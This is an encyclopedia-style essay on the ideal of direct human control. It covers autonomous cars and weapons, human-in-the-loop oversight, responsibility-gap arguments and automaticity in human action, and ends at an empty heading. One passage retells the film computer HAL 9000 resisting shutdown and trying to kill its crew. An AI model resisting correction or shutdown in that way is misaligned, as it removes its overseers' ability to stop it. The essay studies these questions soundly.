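# The ideal of direct human control and the assessment of autonomous machines

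## What direct and conscious control means

The ideal of direct control is the view that a person properly controls an action only by performing it consciously, from moment to moment, with nothing else making decisions in between. In the ethics of technology, it serves as a standard for judging machines, under which a machine is suspect simply because it makes some of the decisions itself. The philosophers Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio named the ideal in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014) to argue against it. The ideal matters most for autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars, which, once started, select and carry out actions without a person choosing each one. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt a similar definition of autonomous weapons, as robots that, after launch, pick and attack targets with no further human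 intervention.

### Steering by hand

A driver who steers a car round a bend by hand, with her mind on the road, meets the ideal about as fully as anyone does in daily life. Her control has five parts, and the ideal asks for all of them together:

- Choice: she selects the movement herself, down to how far she turns the wheel and when.
- Directness: no other decision-maker stands between her choice and the turning of the car.
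- Attention: she has her mind on the steering and uses what she notices to guide it.
- Feedback: she sees and feels the effect of her movement at once.
- Correction: she can adjust the movement while it is under way, or stop it.

A driver has direct control when she chooses an action and performs it herself. She has conscious control when she pays attention to what she is doing and uses that awareness to guide it. Direct control often occurs without much conscious control, and attention often occurs without direct control. On her daily route to work, a driver may take a bend while thinking about a quarrel at the office, so she controls the car directly but hardly consciously. A driving instructor in the passenger seat may give the same bend his full attention while a learner steers, but he does not control the car directly.

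Writers on the subject tend not to distinguish direct control from conscious control. Di Nucci (2016), for example, refers to "conscious/direct control" in *Are drones out of control?*. The distinction matters for the argument because evidence that people do most things without attending to them counts against the demand for conscious control but not the demand for direct control.

A person can want a movement, and the want can cause the movement, without her choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hand loosens. His want caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Harry Frankfurt answered that an action needs guidance while it happens, which a cause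 beforehand does not supply. Other philosophers ask what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, the unnerved climber's hand would have moved in the same way, whereas a man letting go on purpose would have adjusted. The driver at the bend passes both tests, since her hands turn further if the bend tightens. On these accounts, her readiness to correct the steering protects against mistakes and is also part of what makes the steering her action.

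### What "direct" can mean

The word "direct" brings to mind the basic action, a term the American philosopher Arthur Danto introduced in the 1960s. A basic action is something a person does without first doing something else to bring it about. Danto's example of an action that isn't basic is moving a stone by pushing against it. Similarly, the driver turns the car by turning the wheel, and turns the wheel by moving her arms, but she doesn't have to do anything else first to move her arms. *Action and Aberration* points out that what is basic can change with the occasion. Raising an arm is usually basic, but it isn't when a woman uses her right arm to lift her left.

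A person who flips a switch also turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson held that these are three descriptions of a single action, which is a bodily movement. He wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

"Direct" in the ideal of direct control cannot mean "basic", because then nobody would ever have controlled a car or a pencil directly. Even the simplest manual steering works through a mechanism. The wheel rotates a shaft, a gear at the end of the shaft pushes a rod sideways, the rod swings the front wheels, and the car turns only because the tyres grip the road.

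The notion of a basic action is disputed. Michael Thompson's "initial segment" argument is roughly that whoever turns a wheel through ninety degrees first turns it through forty-five, intentionally, as a step towards the whole turn. The same is true of the forty-five degrees and of any smaller turn, so every movement has an earlier action behind it. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, holds that the argument is mistaken, and that an intelligible notion of the basic is available once we consider the agent's own knowledge. The ideal of direct control does not depend on the outcome of this debate, because the objection to machines based on it is not that they add steps between the driver's arm and the road.

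In *Autonomy*, Michael Wheeler takes up Daniel Dennett's point that controlling something does not require controlling every force that acts on it. Gravity and wind affect a free kick in football, but a skilled player who knows enough about the wind can use it to score, even though he cannot control it. Like the wind, a car's steering gear and tyres affect the result without choosing anything. So "direct" control has to mean that no other decision-maker intervenes, where a decision-maker is anything that takes in information about the situation and uses it to select an action.

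One practical sign of a decision-maker is that it can misjudge a situation, whereas a part such as a steering rod can only break. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a driver who died in 2016 after his car, running in autonomous mode, classified a large white truck ahead as part of the sky.

Tennis players who spin a racquet to see who serves deliberately leave the choice to chance, as Wheeler notes. They give up the choice without handing it to another decision-maker, which is a reason to list choice and directness as separate parts.

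The line between a mechanism and a decision-maker is also blurred. Wheeler sets out a proposal by the philosopher Margaret Boden that autonomy comes in degrees along three dimensions: how far a system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the system rather than from an outside designer, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. A device that keeps a car between painted lines would score close to zero on the second and third dimensions, yet it determines how far the front wheels turn. A machine can therefore end a person's direct control while having hardly any autonomy in Boden's sense. Wheeler uses a weaker sense of "autonomous" for systems of this kind, to which people cede a significant degree of control in some domain.

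### The same bend in five cars

With manual steering, the driver supplies all the force. Power steering adds a pump or motor that multiplies that force. Lane-keeping assistance uses a camera to find the painted lines and nudges the steering when the car drifts towards one, but the driver can overpower the nudge. In a supervised self-driving car, the software steers throughout while the driver watches, ready to take the wheel. In a driverless car, the passengers only name a destination.

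A machine's operator is the person who runs or supervises it while it works. In four of these cars, the operator is the person behind the wheel. A driverless car may have an operator in a remote control room, or no operator who is following this particular bend. Delegation means handing a task to another person, a machine or one's own automatic processes. A driver with power steering delegates effort but still makes the decisions, while a driver with lane-keeping assistance begins to delegate decisions as well.

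| Arrangement | Choice | Directness | Attention | Feedback | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual steering | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless her mind wanders | Yes | Yes |
| Power steering | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless her mind wanders | Yes, with a lighter feel at the wheel | Yes |
| Lane-keeping assistance | Mostly | Partly: the system adds small movements of its own | Still needed | Yes, but her own movements and the system's mix | Yes, by overpowering the system |
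| Supervised self-driving | Only whether to use the system, and where to go | No | Needed for watching, no longer for steering | She sees what the software does, not the effect of her own movement | Yes, if she notices in time |
| No driver | Destination only | No | No | No | At most a request to stop |

Power steering leaves all five parts in place. In many systems a computer calculates how much help to give based on the car's speed, but the angle of the front wheels still follows the angle of her hands.

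Lane-keeping assistance is a hard case for the ideal. Read strictly, the ideal is not met, because the system makes decisions between the driver and the car, even if it changes the steering by only a few degrees. Yet few drivers would say they had lost control of the car. A defender of the ideal can plausibly reply that control comes in degrees and that the driver has lost very little of it. But the ideal then needs a way to weigh its parts against each other, and the condition that nothing else decides doesn't provide one. Nor is a driver who steers by hand always closer to the ideal. If she broods over a quarrel while taking a bend, she lacks the attention that an alert supervisor of a self-driving car has.

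The supervised car reverses the roles of driver and machine. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), a record of talks at a forum, reports that Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described a range of ways to share control. At one end the driver controls the car while it in effect looks over her shoulder, and at the other the car is in control while the driver supervises. Lane-keeping assistance is near the driver's end. When the car is in control, the driver's main remaining task is to correct it, and how well she can do that depends on her attention.

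The passenger in the driverless car has almost none of the five parts of direct and conscious control. The company that runs the car may still decide whether it drives at all, on which roads and with what software. The five parts don't cover that kind of power, because they all concern a single movement at the moment it happens.

### In the loop and on the loop

In his talk, Ito also classified the ways of operating unmanned vehicles in war. Under what he called direct control, an operator interacts directly with the vehicle. Under management by consent, the system makes a decision and notifies the operator, who must approve it. Under management by exemption, the system starts to carry out its decision, but the operator can override it. The more common terms for the last two refer to a control loop. A person is in the loop if an action cannot happen before she approves it, and on the loop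 if she watches and can stop it.

A driver supervising a self-driving car is on the loop. Putting her in the loop on a bend would mean that she had to approve each turn of the wheel, and the car would leave the road before she could respond. Human approval suits slower decisions, such as changing lanes on an empty motorway or choosing a target hours before an attack.

Neither position amounts to direct control. The person who approves can only accept or reject a proposal that the machine has put together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being in the loop is enough for control, because a person there may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. Their extreme case is an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. This is one of the ideas behind the demand for "meaningful" human control over weapons. A rule that puts a person in the loop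 therefore requires much less than the ideal of direct control does.

### A description of action and a standard for machines

The 2014 chapter appeared in a volume on robots in film and opens with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the first part of the film, HAL does every task faster and better than the crew. Later it malfunctions, resists the crew's attempt to switch it off and tries to kill them all. The crew had given up direct control from the start, apparently without harm, but later they also lose the ability to correct HAL.

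Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that nobody need, in principle, fear a machine merely because no person controls it directly and consciously. Anyone who wants to state the ethical and political risks of automation must therefore take on the harder task of finding where delegation to robots stops being sustainable, in theory and in practice. The qualification "in principle" matters because the same chapter accepts that some risks require direct conscious control.

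The ideal of direct human control covers two claims. The first is a description of action, that people who control what they do act consciously and with nothing else deciding for them. The second is a standard for machines, that people should use a machine only to the extent that it leaves them that kind of control. Neither claim entails the other. If the description is false because people control most of their walking and typing without attending to it, a government could still insist on direct control of missiles because of the damage they can do. Even if the description is true, a driver might sensibly let the car steer if that made the trip safer.

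Di Nucci blames the widespread fear of military drones on a "bias for conscious/direct control". If he is right, the bias explains why many people find the standard obvious, but a standard can be sound even when people hold it out of habit, so the case against it needs a separate argument. Much of that argument in the 2014 chapter is that delegation is the norm in human action, so delegation to a machine is not in itself something to fear. This follows only if handing a task to a machine is relevantly like handing it to one's own practised reflexes. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio expect two objections to this comparison, that a drone can short-circuit and that people seem to know their own bodies in a way that they know no machine. They reply that bodies malfunction too, and that people often don't know what makes them act.

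## Why direct control became a standard for responsible technology

People appeal to the ideal of direct control, usually without naming it, when they say that a machine should stay a tool, that someone must answer for what it does, or that people ought to run their own lives. These are different reasons for wanting direct human control, and each needs to be tested separately.

### The tool in the hand

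On the tool picture, all technology is like a hammer, which does nothing until someone swings it. If the hammer hits a thumb, the person swinging it is at fault. Machines likewise carry out their users' decisions and make none of their own. On this view, a machine that does make decisions is a defective tool, and the way to repair it is to give those decisions back to the user.

In his essay *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger discussed the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology, which holds that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. The two parts belong together because people set ends and make the means to reach them. Heidegger thought the definition was correct but denied that it captured the essence of technology. He also saw that people who think of technology as a means always try to control it properly,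 and that their wish to master it grows more urgent the more it threatens to slip from human control.

The instrumental definition does not by itself require direct control. Heidegger applied it to power stations and jet aircraft as well as to hand tools, and nobody guides each turn of a turbine. Someone who accepts the definition can therefore accept a driverless car as a means of getting to work. The demand for direct control comes from the example of the hammer, which is only one kind of means.

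In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) divided the common idea of mastery into three beliefs: that people know best the things they have made, that they have those things firmly under control, and that technology is neutral, so the good or harm it does depends on how people use it. He granted that these beliefs sound reasonable, but thought modern technology had made them doubtful. By "technology" he meant far more than devices. He traced his interest in it to a speech at Berkeley in December 1964, in which the speaker urged students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine, which was an institution.

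In Winner's account, one way of losing mastery is "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio, an audio journal, explains in its notes on the book as people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. A review quoted by the publisher Penguin Random House describes the result as artefacts that limit or even determine what people think they want.

A commuter in a city built around roads, for example, might directly control her car but be unable to do without it, because she can reach shops, schools and offices only by car. Direct control of each machine is therefore not enough for mastery in Winner's sense, and anyone who worries about mastery also has to ask who decides what gets built.

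Learning machines challenge the view of machines as tools more immediately, because even their makers may not know what they will do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that an ordinary device remains a tool because its operating manual describes how it will behave in normal use. The manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, who can now handle the device predictably. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If the owner burns her house down with it, she is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because people don't expect candles to explode.

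Nobody can write a manual of this kind for a machine that keeps changing after it is sold. Matthias describes how programmers gradually gave up control and became creators of "software organisms". A conventional programmer writes every instruction, and can find and correct the ones that are wrong. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights, which its designers cannot read as they would a set of rules, so they can only test how the network behaves. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the learning can continue while the machine is in use, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Such a system also has to make mistakes to learn, and its maker must allow them.

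Many systems now in use stop learning before their release. This makes them easier to test, though their weights are still hard to interpret.

All this shows that the tool picture describes learning machines badly, but not that people should avoid them. People should avoid them only if there is something wrong with using a machine that nobody steers, and the usual objection is that nobody could then answer for the harm it does. The philosopher Nordmann, in a response to Winner, remarks that current discussions of autonomous vehicles are all concerned with ascribing responsibility.

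### The argument from responsibility

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible only for what they control.
2. Nobody controls what an autonomous machine does.
3. So nobody is responsible for what an autonomous machine does.

If the conclusion is true, autonomous machines create responsibility gaps, which are situations where a machine causes harm that seems to call for blame, but there is nobody it would be fair to blame. The argument becomes a case for direct control if we add the premise that people should not use machines that create such gaps.

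Matthias begins with a vehicle on Mars that a NASA technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and uses this information to choose its route. It also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that caused this. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

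In Matthias's second case, a learning lift in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost to her firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold it responsible. He does not propose going back to simpler lifts, because he thinks some tasks are too complex for machines that do not learn. Morality and law therefore, in his view, have to find a way of dealing with the gap.

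Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, does argue for a prohibition, but only in war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken its target. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but none that could justify it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame and rules each of them out:

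- The programmer: If the makers warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. In any case, a system that learns can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer: An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place, and armies prefer to treat autonomous weapons in the same way. A shell, however, does not choose where it lands. The more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.
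- The machine: Holding a machine responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in ways that would move others to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow doubts that any machine will have this capacity. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults who send them into battle do not control them, yet too young to answer for what they do. He adds a principle of just war, that someone must be able to take responsibility for the deaths a war causes. He regards this as the least respect owed to an enemy, which is close to the argument that killing by machine violates human dignity. Under this principle, it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.

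Sparrow does not apply the argument to "fire and forget" missiles, which follow a target without further guidance, because he thinks they raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He also accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for some time, but he expects approval to become a handicap as combat gets faster. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to tell friend from foe, and Sparrow asks who is responsible if the computer is wrong.

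### One word in two premises

The argument is valid only if "control" means the same thing in both premises.

People are often responsible for things they do not control directly. A man who cuts the brakes of his neighbour's car is to blame for the crash, even though he never touches the steering wheel. A driver may be too drunk to avoid a pedestrian, but he is still responsible because he could have left his keys at home. Similarly, nobody directly controls what an autonomous machine does, since the machine selects its own actions, but someone may still be responsible for it.

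If "control" instead includes indirect control, such as the power to prepare, limit or prevent something, then it is much more plausible that people are responsible only for what they control. But it is no longer obvious that nobody controls an autonomous machine, because engineers decide what it can do, companies decide whether to sell it, and an officer decides whether and when to launch it, and over what area.

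A reader who finds both premises convincing has probably made an easy mistake, taking "control" to mean control in general in the premise about responsibility and direct control in the premise about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can "directly control or intervene in" the behaviour of computers, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

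However, Matthias and Sparrow also give a reason to doubt indirect control. Both stress that the makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, and a person who cannot predict an outcome may have no useful power over it even in advance. Their argument is strongest as a claim that learning prevents indirect control as well. The lack of direct control does not establish that claim, which depends on what the makers and users could have known and done beforehand.

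Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers also counts against him. He writes that nobody is responsible for the deaths when child armies kill civilians. Yet a commander who arms ten-year-olds and sends them into a village seems fully responsible for the killings, even though he does not choose whom they shoot. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of sending the children and not of each shot. But if guilt for sending them is enough to make him responsible for the deaths, then an officer who sends a machine he knows to be unreliable would also be responsible for the deaths it causes.

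### Designers, makers and regulators

*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) develops the reply from indirect control into a theory. It distinguishes the operators of a machine from its "enablers", who include designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous machine always has enablers, even though it has no operator. If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame.

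They compare machines with organisations, where the same pattern is familiar. In one of their examples, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to provide crucial safety measures, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The staff who run that part of the plant are involved in the accident, but they have an excuse because the safety officers and managers should have provided those measures.

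Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that philosophers forget, when a machine is involved, that sometimes nobody is to blame. A sober, careful driver, for example, may hit someone because the sun is in her eyes. Sparrow reasons that a human pilot would face trial for bombing the surrendering soldiers, and he seems to assume that the same amount of blame must be due when a machine bombs them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a machine with no grasp of moral reasons is better compared to a young child, because when a young child does damage, nobody thinks that blame is due but cannot be assigned to anyone.

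They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine did but no human is available to take it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So blame cannot be fitting where blaming someone is impossible.

This result depends heavily on how a responsibility gap is defined. If it is a harm that only *seems* to call for blame, the idea is coherent, and that appearance may matter a good deal to the victim's family. The reminder to look for enablers is the more useful part of their reply, because it applies under any definition.

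In their view, the real fault in a dangerous machine is a control gap, meaning that it has less control over its behaviour than it ought to have. The standard is moral control, their term for the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is close to what other philosophers call guidance control. A machine that lacks this ability should at least behave as if it had it. People can have control gaps too. Alcohol makes a driver worse at noticing and responding to danger, so a drunk driver exposes others to an unacceptable risk even if he hits no one.

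How much control a machine should have depends on how much risk to others is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that the limit may be stricter for machines than for people, so a self-driving car that crashes slightly less often than a human driver is not automatically acceptable. Enablers have a duty to prevent control gaps and to close any that appear. They can be at fault for neglecting this duty even before an accident happens.

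Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways of closing a control gap. Enablers can make the machine a genuine moral agent, though this is at best a distant prospect. They can give its operators meaningful human control, so that the operators understand the machine and can intervene effectively. They can add safety barriers to prevent accidents or limit the damage. Finally, they can restrict the conditions in which the machine works, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Only meaningful human control requires an operator, and even that does not require the operator to perform every action, so a regulator could close a control gap without giving anyone direct control of the machine.

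Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses unacceptable risks, so a harmless machine that nobody could influence would have no gap. A defender of direct control may object, with some justification, that this replaces the subject of control with that of safety. But the responsibility argument was about harm that nobody could answer for, so anyone who still wants a person in control of a harmless machine needs another reason.

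### Harms nobody could foresee, and harms with many authors

An engineer is indirectly to blame for harm a machine causes only if she knew, or should have known, that her work could lead to that kind of harm. The man who cut the brakes knew what was likely to follow, but the behaviour of a learning machine may surprise everyone.

Much depends on how precisely the engineer has to foresee the harm. The maker of Matthias's lift could not know that it would strand a particular executive on a particular floor. But anyone who builds a lift that learns by trial and error knows that it will sometimes keep people waiting too long, and could add a rule that every call must be answered within five minutes. Matthias also imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. Nobody taught it to gallop, but a company that sells a robot able to change its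 own gait can foresee collisions in family homes and limit the robot's speed.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. He also argues that knowing 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best does not help assign responsibility, because it does not guarantee against errors. Such a guarantee is too strict a requirement. People hold a drug company responsible for testing a drug and reporting how often bad reactions occur, even though it cannot predict which patients will have them.

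Some harms will still be of a kind that even a careful maker could not have foreseen. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would class them as accidents, and Matthias treats the loss of the remotely steered Mars vehicle the same way. The worry is that a widely used technology could make such accidents routine. Sparrow accepts that nobody can justly be held responsible for some deaths in war, but he rejects any weapon that typically causes such deaths. His objection would hold against a weapon that did this, but we cannot tell whether a particular weapon does just from its being called "autonomous". That depends partly on testing and the conditions of its use.

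A different problem arises when many people contribute to a harm. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, discuss a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour some of a substance into a lake. Any two of their three amounts are enough to poison it, so the lake would have been poisonous even if one of them had poured nothing. Under a strict test, a person is responsible only if the outcome would have changed had that person alone acted differently, so none of the three is responsible.

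Van de Poel and Sand think that all three are equally responsible. They suggest a weaker test, which a person passes if their action would make the difference in some possible situation. For example, if only one of the others had poured, a second share would have made the difference. They admit that this test may be too weak, but expect the right one to lie somewhere between the two.

Developing a machine can resemble the case of the lake. A supplier may provide slightly unbalanced data, an engineer may skip a check, and a manager may shorten the testing period, though none of these lapses alone would have caused a crash. Spreading the causes among several people does not show that all of them are innocent. But if each lapse is minor, each person may deserve only minor blame, and the total may look small beside a death. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks cite the philosopher Christian List, who fears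 that human responsibility for an AI system's action may fall short of what a person would bear for the same action. They answer that the comparison with a person sets the wrong standard. Many victims would probably find this unsatisfying, but it is hard to see how direct control would help if it meant a more dangerous machine with a single driver to blame.

Blame may also be the wrong thing to focus on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A company might admit fault for a bad automated decision and compensate the victim, yet be unable to explain why the system decided as it did. Accountability would then have failed even though there was someone to blame.

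### Taking responsibility before having control

The premise that people are responsible only for what they control is most convincing when "responsible" means "open to blame". Van de Poel and Sand show how other kinds of responsibility differ. Suppose a man's arm jerks during a seizure and hits a woman in the face. It would be wrong to blame him, but she can still reasonably ask him why he did it, and if she is hurt, he ought to help her once he has recovered. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes it seem that when no one can be blamed, no one is responsible in any sense.

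Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to it that something happens. The director of a bus company has this kind of responsibility for passengers' safety, although she does not drive the buses and cannot rule out a terrorist attack. According to Van de Poel and Sand, she needs a workable way of keeping passengers safe in normal circumstances, and the ability to monitor it and intervene. She can meet these requirements through indirect control, by hiring qualified drivers, buying sound vehicles and having mechanics inspect them.

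People can also take on responsibilities before they have the control needed to fulfil them. Van de Poel and Sand describe a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She has no power to install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so it would be unfair for others to make her responsible for road safety there. But she can take on that responsibility herself, and then organise her neighbours or stand for the city council. Her commitment is reasonable if she has good grounds to believe that she can gain enough influence before too long.

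A manufacturer could do the same with a learning machine by committing itself to the machine's safe behaviour, even though it cannot yet control everything the machine will learn. It would then have to acquire the means to keep that commitment, such as continuous monitoring and a way to recall or disable machines already sold. Van de Poel and Sand argue that such commitments usually go beyond what morality requires, but can become obligatory when the problem is serious, when the agent is unusually able to deal with it, or when the agent is closely connected to it. A company that profits from putting a risky machine on the road seems to meet at least the last of these conditions.

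Van de Poel and Sand acknowledge that the proposal has limits. A new responsibility can conflict with existing ones, and new means of control can bring new risks. They mention attempts to engineer the climate as an example. A commitment also does not settle who is to blame afterwards. If the manufacturer does everything it promised and the machine still causes an unforeseeable accident, the promise gives the victim a reason to expect help but does not make the accident the manufacturer's fault.

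### Control as something worth having

Someone might want people to stay in control even if every question about responsibility had an answer. Nyholm (2022) asks in *A new control problem?* whether control is valuable only as a means, usually to safety, or also as an end in itself. He observes that discussions of AI mostly treat control as a means and assume that more control is better.

As a means, control is valuable only for what it achieves. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. A passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, and it stops at once, causing a major crash because the passenger had more control than was safe. By the same reasoning, if either steering by hand or software leads to fewer deaths, that is a strong argument for using it. The belief that a person is a reliable safeguard when the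 machine fails also needs evidence.

The case for valuing control as an end in itself starts with self-control. Many philosophers have considered self-control part of virtue, and Immanuel Kant linked it to a person's inner worth. Nyholm adds Martha Nussbaum's view that a good life includes control over one's environment, including political participation and the right to property. People also admire physical mastery for its own sake, such as the gymnast Simone Biles's control of her body in the air or a violinist's control of an instrument.

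Mastery is the best candidate for a value that only direct control can provide. A driver may enjoy handling a mountain road well, and she would lose something if the car did it for her, even if she arrived just as safely. This is a good reason to let people drive where they can do so without endangering others, but not to make a hospital pharmacist count pills by hand or to rule out automatic trains. Exercising a skill is valuable to the person who wants to do it, and other people need not accept extra risk for its sake.

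Self-control gives even less support to the ideal of direct control. Nyholm points out that people have little direct control over their moods. A man in a bad temper cannot just decide to be cheerful, but he may know that a run in the forest or some jazz will help. This control is indirect, but it is still self-control. In another of Nyholm's examples, a passenger controls where a car goes by giving instructions to a willing chauffeur.

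He then lists several aspects of control: whether a thing follows a person's values or instructions, whether she understands it, whether she can monitor it, how precisely she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. Each is a matter of degree, and her control may be more or less reliable in difficult conditions. Control may also be divided among several people, so that nobody has all of it. None of these aspects requires her to make each movement herself. A passenger who knows her chauffeur well might have more control in some of these respects than a nervous driver has alone.

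Nyholm's doubts about more control go beyond safety. He holds that controlling another adult is wrong in itself, however well it turns out, and notes that people call someone a "control freak" for wanting too much control even over things that are rightly theirs. He is sceptical that robots will ever have minds like ours, but thinks complete control over a robot that looks and acts like a person could symbolise the domination of a person. Losing control of such a robot, however, could be dangerous. Because of this dilemma, he generally advises against building humanoid robots without a strong reason.

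Nyholm prefers AI systems that people can regard as extensions of their own agency. This is a looser version of the tool picture. Unlike a hammer, the system responds to its surroundings and pursues goals, but the goals belong to its users, who control themselves by controlling the system. Nyholm applies the idea to groups as well as individuals. A hospital that uses AI for its own goals and keeps the system under its control shows a kind of organisational self-control. On this view, the hospital could have a valuable form of control over its diagnostic software without a doctor making each of the software's decisions.

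## How much conscious control people have over their own actions

Defenders of direct control can present it as the way people already use their own hands and legs, and argue that a machine that acts unwatched falls short of an ordinary human standard. This argument works only if people normally attend to each movement and guide it themselves.

### The pavement and the icy rock

In *The Concept of Mind*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) contrasted two ways of walking. After early childhood, people walk along a pavement without minding their steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, thinks about what he is doing. He saves effort, tests his footing and stays ready for emergencies. He tends not to repeat mistakes, and he keeps and improves any new trick that works. Ryle called the first kind of walking a habit, because each performance copies the last. He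 called the second an intelligent capacity, because the walker adjusts each performance in light of earlier ones. A recruit can be drilled until he shoulders his rifle "in his sleep", but he needs training in judgement to read a map.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio quote this passage to support their claim that someone who has mastered walking controls her steps without doing anything extra. Ryle's example of walking on pavement fits this claim well, but he offered it as an example of blind habit and used the words "skill and judgment" only for the mountaineer. A defender of conscious control could therefore quote the same passage, since in it the more skilful walker is the one who thinks about what he is doing.

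Ryle's account of such thinking makes the passage less useful to that defender. He denied that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. Considering a rule can itself be done well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering, that earlier act would need one too, and nobody could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, finds a similar difficulty in the idea that people act skilfully by instructing themselves. Someone who tells herself to tighten a screw must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one, and she normally applies that knowledge without thinking about it. Even the mountaineer's careful steps depend on abilities that he doesn't consciously direct.

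Ryle also described a boy learning chess. At first he recites the rules to himself before he moves. Soon he follows them without thinking of them. Later he may even be unable to state them, but he is still ready to notice and correct an illegal move, and he protests when his opponent makes one.

### How practice makes a task automatic

Psychologists call behaviour automatic when practice lets it run without attention. In a two-part work of 1977, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin studied how behaviour becomes automatic. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) describes a task in which a person memorised one to four characters, then watched twenty displays flash past, each showing up to four characters. The person had to report whether any of the memorised characters had appeared.

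Under "consistent mapping", people never had to ignore a character that had been a target on another trial. They might always look for digits among consonants, for instance. Under "varied mapping", a target on one trial might be a letter to ignore on the next. With varied mapping, people did much worse when they had more characters to remember or more on the screen. With consistent mapping, these numbers hardly mattered, and even the hardest version was easier than the easiest version with varied mapping. Schneider and Shiffrin concluded that people were using two processes: controlled search, which compares items one at a time and demands attention, and automatic detection, which handles many items at once.

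In an experiment on how automatic detection develops, four new participants had to find nine consonants and ignore nine others. Each participant memorised four letters at a time and saw displays of two letters, each lasting a fifth of a second. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they detected rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent, while false alarms fell from about 12 per cent to 3 per cent. The participants rehearsed the letters with effort for roughly the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped noticing that they were rehearsing.

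Shiffrin and Schneider then swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants they had done so, but detection still fell well below the level at which beginners had started. Participants needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90 per cent, compared with about 900 the first time.

Automatic processes therefore have a drawback as well as a benefit. After training, participants could search displays lasting 120 milliseconds about as well as they would have searched displays lasting 600 to 800 milliseconds using a controlled search. Yet they couldn't cancel what they had learned just by deciding to. Finding letters on a screen is much simpler than most actions, but the same thing seems to happen elsewhere. A British driver who hires a car in France knows that the gear lever is now on her right, but her left hand may still reach for it. An advantage of attentive behaviour is that it can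 be easier to correct than automatic behaviour when circumstances change.

### Experts who watch their own movements

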